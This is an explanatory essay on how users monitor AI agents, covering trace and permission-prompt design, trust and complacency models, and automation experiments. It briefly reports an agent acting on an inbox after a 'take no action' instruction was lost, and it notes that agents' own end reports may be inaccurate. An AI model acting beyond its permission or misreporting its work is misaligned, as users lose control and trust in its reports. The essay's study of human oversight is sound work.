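# How people watch AI agents at work: trust, monitoring and interface design

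## What a user can see and do while an agent works

An AI agent is software that pursues a user's goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, running code, operating a web browser or sending messages. A chatbot's user reads an answer before acting on it, whereas an agent acts on its own for minutes or hours, and some of its actions affect other people or are hard to undo. Designers of agent products therefore have to choose how much of the work to show as it happens and when to let the user step in.

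Users disagree about how much of an agent's work they want to see. The summary *Showing AI agent work in UI requires progressive disclosure* quotes a February 2026 post by the product designer Luke Wroblewski, *Showing the Work of Agents in UI*, which says that some users find an agent's work overwhelming and want the interface to "focus purely on results", while others call seeing the work "essential for monitoring". The quoted passage gives no numbers, but user tests suggest a similar split. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try simple tasks with two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. The participants generally completed the tasks, but they complained that the agents communicated too much and found that the products did not fit different styles of working together. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* reports early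 tests of an interface that could make an agent's messages more or less prominent. Preferences "diverged sharply", with some users tired out by the most prominent setting and others glad of the guidance.

Designers also disagree about how much to show. The developer Linus Lee, quoted in LangChain's *UX for agents part 1*, deliberately made one interface "as opaque as possible", arguing that once users trust such a system they can delegate to it without micromanaging. Smashing Magazine's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (2026) criticises both extremes. It argues that hiding everything leaves users feeling powerless, while streaming everything trains them to ignore the stream until something breaks, and by then they lack the context to fix it. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measured result, but it explains why "show more" and "show less"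 are both poor general rules.

### One task from start to finish

The owner of a small firm might have 120 invoices from March and April in one folder. She asks an agent to rename each file by supplier and date, sort the files into one folder per month, and email any supplier whose invoice for either month is missing. One supplier, a paper merchant, writes dates with the day first, so its invoice for 3 April is dated 03/04/2026. The agent reads this as 4 March.

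Before the agent starts work, many products can show a plan: read the dates, rename, sort, look for gaps, write to suppliers. The owner can edit it, for example by deleting the last step or changing "send" to "draft". *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, recommends that interfaces also show the agent's interpretation of the task at this point, so that users can compare it with their own expectations. A plan with the usual level of detail would not help with the paper merchant, because "read the dates" doesn't show that dates come in two formats. The owner could add a line about it, but only if she had already thought of the problem.

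Once the run starts, the smallest display is a status line, such as "Reading invoice 43 of 120". Designers advise that it plainly state the operation. For a payment task, Smashing Magazine's *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)* (2026) recommends "Verifying account routing numbers" over a message about thinking hard about the user's money, which could cause panic. A count of finished items also helps people see how much of the wait remains, so they can decide whether to watch, switch tasks or fetch coffee, as the usability website UX Tigers points out. Much agent work is harder to count than invoices, though. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users at a large technology company for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, and one reckoned that a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour".

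Behind the status line there is usually a trace, which records the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and any reasoning the product displays. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and found traces inside the chat, next to the cursor, and beside whichever part of a document the agent was changing. Users could follow them live or go back to them later. Feng and colleagues note that the value of displayed reasoning for oversight depends on how faithfully it reflects the process that produced the action. In the invoice run, the trace would show that the agent opened a scanned file, took the date as 4 March and moved the file to the March folder. The mistake is visible there, but a reader would have to know how this merchant writes its dates to recognise it.

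While the agent works, the owner can interrupt it, which means stopping or redirecting it partway. One of Pu and colleagues' interviewees interrupted an agent after seeing it "looking at the wrong folder". Some products also offer takeover, in which the user does part of the task by hand. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives the example of Operator, which lets the user take control of the browser. Feng and colleagues ask whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how it should roll back what it has just done. If the owner stops the agent at the sixtieth invoice, for example, half the files in her folder will follow the new naming scheme and half the old one.

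Some actions produce a permission prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. For example, if the agent finds no April invoice from the paper merchant, it drafts an email asking for it, and the prompt shows the address and the text before the email is sent. According to *How might AI agents make work visible?*, by a UK government design team, people who grant permission need a clear picture of what the agent proposes, what it is doing and what comes next. A checkpoint is a planned pause at which the user confirms or corrects the whole course of the work, for instance after the sorting and before any email.

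An agent reliably waits for a user's approval only if the software enforces the wait. Summer Yue asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to take no action until she said so. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the system condenses the earlier conversation to save space, and the instruction was lost. An instruction like hers works only while it remains in the model's context and the model follows it, whereas a permission prompt in the program that executes the actions depends on neither.

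When the run ends, the owner may get a list of changes (120 old names beside 120 new ones), a final summary ("Sorted 120 invoices and contacted one supplier about a missing invoice") and a log, which is the saved trace. She can undo the renaming if the product saved the old names and locations, but she cannot unsend the email. *Babysitting AI Agents* describes users at this point as choosing between relying on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, and reading the trace themselves. Reading a raw trace is slow because it lists events in order, and the reader has to work out how each one relates to the original request.

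### Seeing, attending, approving and verifying

Discussions of oversight often fail to distinguish between having an agent's work on the screen, paying attention to it, approving it, and confirming that it is correct. For example, a user whose agent is filing invoices can do any of the first three and still end up with a paper merchant's invoice in the wrong month.

A user can ignore the agent's trace even when it is on screen. It can scroll past in a side panel while she talks on the phone. Some products try to make the user pay attention. Operator has a "watch mode", which requires her to supervise the agent directly while it is on sensitive pages such as email or banking sites. Feng and colleagues doubt that this requirement does much to guarantee attention. They compare it with the rule that drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving keep their hands on the wheel, which drivers can obey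 while paying no attention to the road.

A user who reads every line of an agent's output can still miss events or be unable to judge what the agent is doing. One of Pu and colleagues' interviewees kept missing the moment when a run finished, despite watching for it. Another, who had no technical background and could not evaluate the agent's actions, relied on trust instead, saying "I basically trust it". Trust in this sense is the expectation that the agent will do the task properly when the user cannot fully check it.

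Approval is a decision about what the agent may do. When the owner allows the email, she has checked the recipient and the wording, and both are fine. But the email falsely claims that the April invoice never arrived, and she can't learn this from the prompt. Her click on "allow" records that she consented, but not whether she had grounds to.

To verify the work, she needs something to compare it with. She could open the merchant's PDF, or notice that the March folder now holds two of that merchant's invoices and the April folder has none. Either check takes a minute and doesn't require her to have watched the run. The misread date is a silent defect, a mistake that triggers no error message and fails no automatic check. Every file opened, every renaming succeeded, and the email reached its address. Researchers who build tests for oversight have begun to target such mistakes. *What Did the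 Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent made during a long run without telling the user, and whether they can point to evidence that would let the user check those choices. They include assumptions the agent made because its instructions were incomplete, such as the one about the date format.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), oversight requires both attending and verifying: users must trace and understand what the agent did and also evaluate whether it did the task correctly. In the paper's preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, users were often unaware of their lapses. If people do not notice their own lapses, their statements about how carefully they check reflect what they intend and remember but are a poor guide to what they catch.

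### Auto-approve, long runs and several agents

If the agent had to ask before every change, the invoice job would produce 241 prompts: 120 renamings, 120 moves and one email. Answering them at five seconds each would take the owner about 20 minutes, and she would probably have stopped reading them by the hundredth. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. Usage records give some idea of how often people simply say yes.

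Under auto-approve, the agent acts without asking the user about each action. She can still see the trace on the screen and press the stop button, but no action has to wait for her approval. To prevent a mistake, she has to notice the problem herself and stop the agent before it acts. Otherwise she can only review the work after completion, when she can easily move files back but can't unsend an email.

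The setting need not apply to every action. Feng and colleagues found systems that let users write their own rules about when the agent must ask. Those rules override any general permission, such as the auto-run mode in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The owner could let the agent rename and move files freely within one folder but require a prompt before anything leaves the firm, which would cut 241 prompts to one. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a test in which one participant similarly wanted to see the plan before execution without having to approve every step.

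Prompts also cause delays when the user is away. An agent that stops to ask has to wait for a reply, so a user who steps away from a run with many prompts may come back to find it has hardly begun. Pu and colleagues observe that the agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so a user who turns to other work has to keep an eye on the agent as well.

Watching an agent's run also takes as long as the run itself. That is tolerable for two minutes, but UX Tigers describes agent jobs that outlast a feature film. A user who watches one of those from start to finish may save effort but saves no time. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, felt that following an agent too closely turned them from a beneficiary of AI into "more of a maintainer".

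A user running several agents at once cannot watch them all continuously. Haldar notes in *Human-Agent Interaction Is Becoming the Bottleneck* that the main selling point of Cursor 3.0 is managing many agents in parallel from one screen. A user who divides her attention evenly among three agents sees less than a third of what each one does, because switching between them also takes time. She has to choose where to look, and an interface that gives every step of every agent the same prominence does not help her choose.

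### What the evidence has to settle

In this section, "watchers" are users who monitor a given run closely, following the work while it is under way and ready to intervene, and "non-watchers" are users who do not. These may be two kinds of people, or the same people in different situations. Wroblewski's remark suggests two groups with settled tastes, in which case a product could ask each user once and remember the answer. Other reports suggest that people move between the two. Ten of the 12 users whom Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched their agents, and 11 switched to other work during waits, so at least nine did both. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that 40.2% of survey respondents reported letting agents run with little active monitoring, but its interviews showed that oversight changed with risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure. The practitioner's blog post *AI manager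 styles from full visibility to pure outcomes* describes one person changing over time: after a hundred correct file edits, you stop watching each one and begin to review what the agent delivers. If people commonly change in these ways, a fixed preference setting would often be wrong for the same user.

Watching an agent less may make oversight worse if people also skip the check at the end. But *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites research in which developers did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and relied more on review afterwards, so some people who don't watch may have postponed their oversight without reducing it. The invoice owner who goes to lunch and then counts the paper merchant's invoices will find the mistake, which she might have missed if she had stayed and read the whole trace. However, she will find it too late to stop the email. Judging whether watching less worsens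 oversight therefore requires looking at what people catch, how long it takes them, and whether they catch it before an action they cannot undo.

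## When it pays to look: models of trust and monitoring

If the invoice owner goes to lunch during a run, an onlooker can't tell whether she is careless or has judged correctly that staying wasn't worth her time. Engineers who studied pilots, plant operators and other supervisors of machines modelled this choice between watching and leaving decades before AI agents existed. Their models give a standard for judging when someone watches too little. They also suggest why some users might watch and others might not, even if everyone thinks in much the same way.

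### What trust rests on

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They use "agent" for both people and automation. Beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the automation, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. People may therefore trust automation without relying on it, or rely on it with little trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and a user who ignores her agent's trace may have little trust in the agent but be too busy to read it.

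Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. The invoice owner might have some of each: forty folders sorted without a visible error, a rough idea of how the agent reads dates, and the vendor's statement that the product handles office paperwork. People also infer one from another. After forty tidy folders, she may conclude that the agent has a sound method for reading dates, even though none of those folders contained an ambiguous one. According to the research that Lee and See review, trust that rests on only one of these bases tends to be more fragile than trust that rests on several.

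People can trust automation before they have seen much of its performance. In one experiment by Muir and Moray, operators read a description of what the automation was for and had high trust in its purpose from the start. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available and does not develop in fixed stages. New users of an AI agent are in a similar position, since they have usually seen a product page or a demonstration before they run the agent themselves.

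Calibration is how closely trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and it can lead to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the automation's capabilities, which Lee and See call distrust and others call under-trust, is likely to lead to disuse. For instance, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

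Trust can also be right on average but wrong for the tasks that matter. Lee and See define "resolution" as how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" as whether it attaches to a particular function or moment. The invoice agent may rename files perfectly but misread dates that put the day first. An owner who rates the whole agent as "pretty good" may be about right on average, but she trusts it too much with the paper merchant's invoices and too little with the renaming.

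### Trust compared with self-confidence

Whether people hand a task to a machine also depends on how well they think they could do it themselves. Lee and Moray studied operators of a simplified simulated plant who could leave a pump to an automatic controller or run it by hand. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the controller tended to run the pump by hand, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the controller. An equation that tracked these quantities over time accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in the operators' overall patterns of reliance. It also showed that trust and reliance took time to adjust to events.

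Other work that Lee and See review fits this finding. Errors by a vehicle navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In one study, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system that was modelled on their performance and was exactly as good.

Lee and Moray's operators chose between doing the job and delegating it. The user of an AI agent can also delegate the job and watch. Users who are confident in their own ability may be less willing to delegate, but they have more to gain from watching. A bookkeeper may be reluctant to delegate her invoices, but if she does, she can recognise a misread date. Someone who knows nothing about bookkeeping has more reason to delegate and less to gain from watching. Pu and colleagues' non-technical interviewee was in that position. If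 such a user monitors the agent very little, that may have little to do with a high opinion of it.

### The cost of looking

In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a method for deciding how long the supervisor of a process should wait between looks. Each look carries a penalty, but it lets the supervisor reset the controls using the best information available, which grows staler the longer he waits. To value that information in advance, he works out his best response to each possible reading and the payoff that would follow, then averages the payoffs according to how likely the readings are. The best interval gives the highest payoff after subtracting the penalties for looking.

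A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows the same trade-off for an AI agent. Suppose that checking the agent takes the user one minute, including the time to get back to her other work. The agent goes wrong about once in 200 minutes, everything it does from then on is wasted, and a check always reveals and fixes the problem. Count a wasted minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of hers. If she checks every T minutes, checking takes 1/T of her time. The agent goes wrong, on average, halfway between two checks, so the wasted fraction of its time is about T/2 × 1/200, or T/400. The combined loss is lowest when the two losses are equal, at T = 20. It is then about 6 minutes an hour, compared with about 13 if she checks every 5 minutes or only every 80.

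People depart from the ideal schedule, and in at least one laboratory task they looked too often. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly wandering signal, with a score that penalized both sampling and squared prediction error. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when the best strategy called for them. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out which beliefs about the signal would bring each participant's choices closest to optimal. This separates misunderstanding how the process behaves from understanding it but still choosing badly, which look the same to an observer.

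Moray and Inagaki applied this reasoning to complacency in 2000. A supervisor who divides her attention optimally will still miss some failures because she will be looking elsewhere when they happen. A missed failure therefore proves complacency only if she looked less often than an optimal observer would have. In the example above, a user who looks every 20 minutes will sometimes find that the agent has been going wrong for 15 minutes, through no fault of her own. Moray and Inagaki also argued that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, a post by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

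Their test is fair but hard to apply, because somebody has to specify what the optimal observer would do. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable used monitoring strategies with higher penalties than the others did, which is stronger evidence of poor monitoring than a count of missed failures would be. However, the best strategy in this model did not depend on how reliable the automation was, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary view that a reliable machine needs less watching. Any such verdict also depends on the penalties the modeller chooses, and an observer rarely knows how much a private user of an AI agent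 values her time or how much a mistake would hurt her.

### A threshold for watching one run

For a single run, the choice can come down to one comparison. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it comes from none of the works above. The user watches if

p × d × L > c

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the agent will make a serious mistake in this run, and d is the chance that she would catch the mistake by watching. L is the loss she would avert by catching it, and c is the effort she spends watching. Both L and c are simplest to measure in minutes of her time. L includes only damage that a check at the end would be too late to prevent, so a misfiled invoice adds almost nothing to L, while a mistaken email to a supplier adds much more.

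Suppose that watching catches half of all mistakes (d = 0.5), that catching a mistake saves an hour (L = 60 minutes), and that watching takes 4 minutes of attention. Then watching is worthwhile only if the probability of a mistake, p, is above 4 / (0.5 × 60) = 0.133, or a little more than one in eight.

Her belief changes with experience. If it starts at 1/4, as if she had already seen four runs and one had gone wrong, and each clean run adds one to the denominator, then after k clean runs it is 1/(4 + k). She still watches after three clean runs, when her belief is 1/7 (0.143), and stops after four, when it is 1/8 (0.125). If she would lose 600 minutes to a mistake instead of 60, the threshold drops to 0.0133. Her belief exactly equals that threshold after 71 clean runs, and she stops watching after 72.

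The other terms matter as much as the stakes. In the example of the merchant's ambiguous dates, a user who doesn't know about the format might have only a 2% chance of spotting the mistake. Even with 600 minutes at stake and a belief of 1/4, watching would then save her an average of 0.25 × 0.02 × 600 = 3 minutes, less than the 4 it takes. She is right not to watch, even though a serious mistake is likely, because watching would hardly ever reveal it. A better display could change that by raising d. It could also lower c. If a clearer trace cut the time spent watching from 4 minutes to 2 in the original example, she would watch 12 clean runs before stopping instead of 4. This gives some substance to Moray and Inagaki's remark about system design, since the same person with the same attitude watches three times as many runs when each takes half the time to watch.

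The terms also help clarify what people mean by complacency. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones to drop the label and ask instead how people perceive risk and how much of it they tolerate. In the model, a user who underestimates p has misperceived the risk. A user who estimates p correctly, but stops checking because her time is worth more to her than the expected loss, has decided to tolerate the risk. Better information about the agent's mistakes would change the first user's behaviour but might not change the second's.

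Nobody works this out before each run, and the model doesn't require it. Habits learned from experience could produce much the same pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) uses a connectionist model, a network of simple linked units that learns from examples, to explain several standard laboratory findings on complacency, including the decline in monitoring and the effect of occasionally handing control back to the operator. If such a network can reproduce these findings, a person may come to watch less without deciding to.

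### How small differences produce a sharp split

Suppose many users have each had ten clean runs and put the chance of a mistake at 1/14. They differ only in how much they have at stake, which ranges evenly from a few minutes to several hours. With d = 0.5 and c = 4, watching is worthwhile for those with more than 112 minutes at stake, so a user with 125 minutes at stake watches the run and a user with 100 does not. A record of their behaviour would show one group that watches and another that doesn't, although the stakes vary smoothly and every user applies the same rule. The same split would appear if trust or the time spent watching varied smoothly instead. One person would also move between the groups as her stakes changed from job to job.

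The split is sharp partly because the model treats watching as all or nothing. In the earlier calculation, where the user could glance as often as she liked, the best interval would shorten from 20 minutes to a little over 6 if each wasted minute mattered ten times as much. This gradual change would produce frequent and occasional glancers, with plenty of people in between. A sharp division is more likely where watching briefly is of little use, for instance because the user has to read several minutes of trace before she can understand what the agent is doing now.

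Feedback can also widen small differences in trust between people. Lee and Moray found that changes in trust and changes in reliance could reinforce each other until operators used either fully automatic or fully manual control. Lee and See explain how this might start with two operators whose initial trust differs only slightly, but enough that one switches the automation on and the other leaves it off. The operator who uses it sees it work and trusts it more. The other does not see it work, because operators can observe how well an automatic pump controller performs only while it is running the pump. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust fails to recover fully when a faulty system improves.

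### Unseen mistakes and rising trust

In the threshold model, the user counts a run as clean if she knows of no mistake in it. Once she has stopped watching, she counts a run with a silent defect as a success unless she discovers the defect later. Lee and See describe the same loop in general terms: people may monitor highly trusted automation less, so their trust may keep growing even if faults occasionally occur.

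Suppose, in the example, that the agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of ten, but her first four runs are clean and she stops watching. Over the next 46 runs it will make four or five serious mistakes. If none of them is discovered, she will have counted 50 clean runs and will estimate the chance of a mistake at 1/54, or just under 2%. She was still right to stop watching her usual job, because even at the true rate of 10%, watching would save only 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, less than the 4 minutes it takes. But if she gives the agent a job with 400 minutes at stake, she will estimate that watching would save 3.7 minutes and decide not to watch. At the true rate, it would save 20 minutes on average, five times as long as it takes.

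Her count can be too low even when she watches. If she catches only half of the mistakes, she counts the other half as clean runs, and her estimate of the error rate will settle near 5% instead of 10%.

Aerossurance reports a 2015 railway near miss close to Doncaster in which track workers mistook a good outcome for evidence that a practice was safe. They had walked back from the site earlier that day while trains were running, and nothing had happened. They assumed they could do the same after lunch, although the first walk showed only that they had met no train.

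In the model, discovering a mistake corrects the user's count only slightly. Suppose a supplier complains about the tenth run after the other nine seemed clean. The user's belief rises to 2/14 and she resumes watching, but two more clean runs bring it below the threshold and she stops again. Real users may react more strongly. Lee and See report that the worst behaviour of an automated system tends to set people's trust in it, and that a fault's effect is largest at first and then fades. A user who over-reacts in this way will waste some time watching, but she will also notice more of the agent's mistakes. Checking a few finished runs at random would achieve the same with less effort, because it would add some silent defects to her count whether or not she had watched those runs.

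### How many agents one person can supervise

With several agents, the cost of watching one of them includes the neglect of the others. Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate how many robots an operator can handle with a quantity they call fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it back on course. Fan-out is the number of robots or agents one person can manage at once. For AI agents that can run alone for 12 minutes and then need 3 minutes of attention, fan-out is (12 + 3) / 3 = 5, because while one agent runs alone, the user can attend to four others for 3 minutes each.

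That figure is an upper limit, reached only if the agents need help one at a time. If two need help at the same moment, one has to wait. Users also have to recall what each agent was doing. If that takes 2 minutes every time, interaction time rises to 5 minutes and fan-out falls to 3.4, so the user can manage three agents.

Silent defects distort the estimate in the other direction. Neglect time ends when the work stops being acceptable, but the user can respond only to problems she notices. If an agent begins misfiling invoices after 12 minutes but shows no sign of it until minute 57, it will appear to have a neglect time of 57 minutes. She would then calculate a fan-out of 20 and might take on four times as many agents as she can manage. Serving 20 agents would also leave her less time to read any one agent's trace and discover the error.

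### Stable differences between people

The rival explanation of the split is that some people are more trusting, or less vigilant, than others. Psychologists have treated trust as a lasting trait since at least the 1960s. Scores on Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, which measures how much a person tends to trust others, were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between tests seven months apart. For automation, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, developed a questionnaire about a person's tendency to be complacent in a wide variety of situations. They regard this tendency as similar to trust but distinct from it, so a person might have modest expectations of a machine and still be inclined to leave it unwatched.

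Stable differences in self-reported traits do not necessarily lead to stable differences in how well people monitor. Lee and See note that people with a strong general tendency to trust are no more gullible than others, and that in one experiment people who scored high for complacency detected more of the automation's failures. They suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. Several studies found that some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's changed little. If Lee and See's suggestion is right, the lasting difference between users may be how quickly they learn from what the agent does, more than how much they trust it at first.

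The trait account and the threshold account can both be partly right. A trusting disposition could enter the model as a lower starting belief that the agent will make a mistake. A user who starts at 1/10 instead of 1/4 never watches the job with 60 minutes at stake, because 1/10 is already below the threshold. With 600 minutes at stake, she watches until she has seen 66 clean runs, and a more suspicious colleague who starts at 1/4 watches until he has seen 72, so their dispositions hardly matter after long experience. This agrees with research Lee and See cite on trust between people, where predisposition matters most when the situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship develops. But on the smaller job the trusting user learns only about mistakes that come to light without her watching, so her initial trust may last.

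The two accounts predict different behaviour when one person uses an agent for different jobs. If watching depends on disposition, someone who follows every step of the invoice run should also follow the agent while it sorts her holiday photographs. If watching depends on the effort it takes and what is at stake, she will watch the invoices and ignore the photographs, and so will most other people.

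## Experiments on people supervising earlier automation

Complacency began as a label for incidents in aviation. The coding manual of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System described it as self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Applying that definition requires judging after the event which assumptions were justified. Experimenters are in a better position because they control when the automation fails and can count how many failures people catch.

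### Steady automation and a busy supervisor

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs on a simulated flight. The participants used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, and monitored four meters, a job mostly done by a computer. A pointer shifted away from its normal position sixteen times every ten minutes. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. If the automation missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press the right key.

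For some participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The steady and the alternating automation were therefore equally reliable on average and differed only in consistency. The researchers asked everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

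In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, people with the alternating automation caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with steady automation remained low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The people who had worked with steady automation improved but never caught up with the other group.

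Both groups had detected faults well when they did the whole job by hand, so the low detection rate did not come from a lack of ability. The more watchful group also did as well as the other with the joystick and the fuel. This goes some way towards meeting Moray and Inagaki's test for complacency. The experiment did not specify an optimal observer, but it showed that people in the same situation could catch far more faults without doing measurably worse at their other tasks. They may have worked harder to do so, which the scores would not show.

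The reliability of the steady automation made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose computer missed two. This is hard to reconcile with the threshold model, which predicts that someone who sees a machine fail that often will keep watching it. One possible reason is that participants did not know how often it failed. The pointer jumped back to the centre when they caught a fault, but a fault they missed just ended after ten seconds, much as a silent defect passes without any message. People with the alternating automation received the same feedback and stayed alert, however, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment also had only 24 people spread over four schedules, so it could easily have missed a real difference between high and low reliability.

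Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result using psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and similar encounters later reinforce that view. If the automation keeps changing, the view does not settle. The researchers had used this idea to predict the result, which counts in its favour, but they inferred the participants' state of mind from their detection rates.

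A 1993 journal article by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. It also reports that when people had only the meters to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation was steady or not. So a steady record lowered detection only when other work competed for attention. This is probably because neglect was easier to see in the other tasks. A neglected target visibly drifts off centre, while a meter that the automation has failed to correct sits under a green light. After the automation has behaved the same way for a long time, nothing prompts the person to look at the meters more often.

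Poorer automation with an alert supervisor can catch slightly more faults than better automation that people have stopped checking. The poorer automation catches 9 of the 16 faults, so a supervisor who catches 80% of the other 7 brings the total to 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 14.6. The better automation catches 14 with nobody watching.

### Rarer and less obvious failures

Even the better automation in that experiment missed a fault every five minutes, far more often than an airline would accept from an autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance when automation was between 99% and 100% reliable. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to that situation by having the automation fail only once. People who also had manual tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. Each participant had only one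 chance to catch a failure, so little can be learned about any individual from this kind of experiment. But people missed failures even when there was only one, so having too many to keep up with can't be the only reason they miss them.

A separate experiment in the 1992 report used deviations that looked more like normal operation. The researchers fully automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, while the participant did the other two by hand. Occasionally the automation let the target drift slowly, reacted late to a meter, or switched off a pump late. Afterwards, participants reported noticing 50% of the slow drifts, 40% of the late reactions to meters and 25% of the late pump shutoffs. Each figure comes from only six people, and some of them may have noticed a deviation and then forgotten it. Still, the results suggest that people detect fewer mistakes when the mistakes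 are a matter of degree and no pointer is visibly out of place.

### Trust and where people look

People may come to trust a machine that has a good record, and then watch it less. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the link between trust and monitoring in two experiments with a simulated process plant. Operators used the automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

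Participants' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components.

Later experiments contradicted some of Muir and Moray's other findings. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Lee (2020) rebuilt their simulated milk pasteurisation plant and repeated the procedure with 12 male students. Lee later ran it again with engineering students and adapted it to partly automated cars. Muir and Moray had found that trust changed very little with experience, but in Lee's experiments it grew as people used the machine, and it recovered from a fault after the machine had run without errors for a while. Lee also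 disagreed with them about which beliefs best predict trust. These disputes are about how trust develops, so they don't settle whether trust reduces monitoring.

Eye tracking, which measures looking more directly, gives similar results. In simulated automated driving, people who reported more trust tended to check on the automation less often while they worked at a visually demanding task. The kind of trust may also matter. In combined results from three laboratory experiments, people who thought the automation performed well looked at it less, but trust in its methods or purpose showed no such link. A user's monitoring of an agent may therefore depend less on her opinion of its vendor than on how well she has seen it perform.

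The direction of the link between trust and looking is clearer than its strength. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the related question of whether people who trust automation more also depend on it more. Across people, the average correlation was "quite low". Even if trust and looking had a moderate correlation of −0.5, differences in trust would account for only 25% (0.5 × 0.5) of the variation in how often people look. The rest would have to come from things like workload, the stakes and habit.

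Muir and Moray, by contrast, found a high correlation between trust and use. The two results may be compatible. If every operator can see that one pump is bad, they will all trust it less and use it less, so trust and use will correlate strongly even if trusting and suspicious people treat any given pump alike. If the same holds for AI agents, knowing which agents a person trusts less would help predict which ones she watches, but knowing that she trusts agents less than her colleague does would be less useful for predicting which of them watches more.

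### Drivers over several weeks

A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, and participants know that the experimenter may make something fail. Partly automated cars let researchers study supervision in daily life. These cars can hold their speed and their distance from the car ahead, and some can also steer within the lane, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In a field trial lasting about a month, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded drivers who were new to such systems. As the drivers got used to a system that also steered, they became more likely to take their hands off the wheel or turn to something else, such as a phone. A test of first-time users would therefore have overestimated how attentive they were later.

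The trial measured drivers' attention, not whether they missed failures. A driver who glances at her phone on an empty motorway may have judged correctly that she could safely look away. Partial automation also does not affect all drivers in the same way. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings in the research on it.

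What drivers know about a system beforehand affects how their trust in it develops. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on drivers' use of automation, describes an experiment in which people drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times within six weeks, using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. One group had a correct description of the system, another had one that omitted some of its problems, and a third had one that included problems that never occurred.

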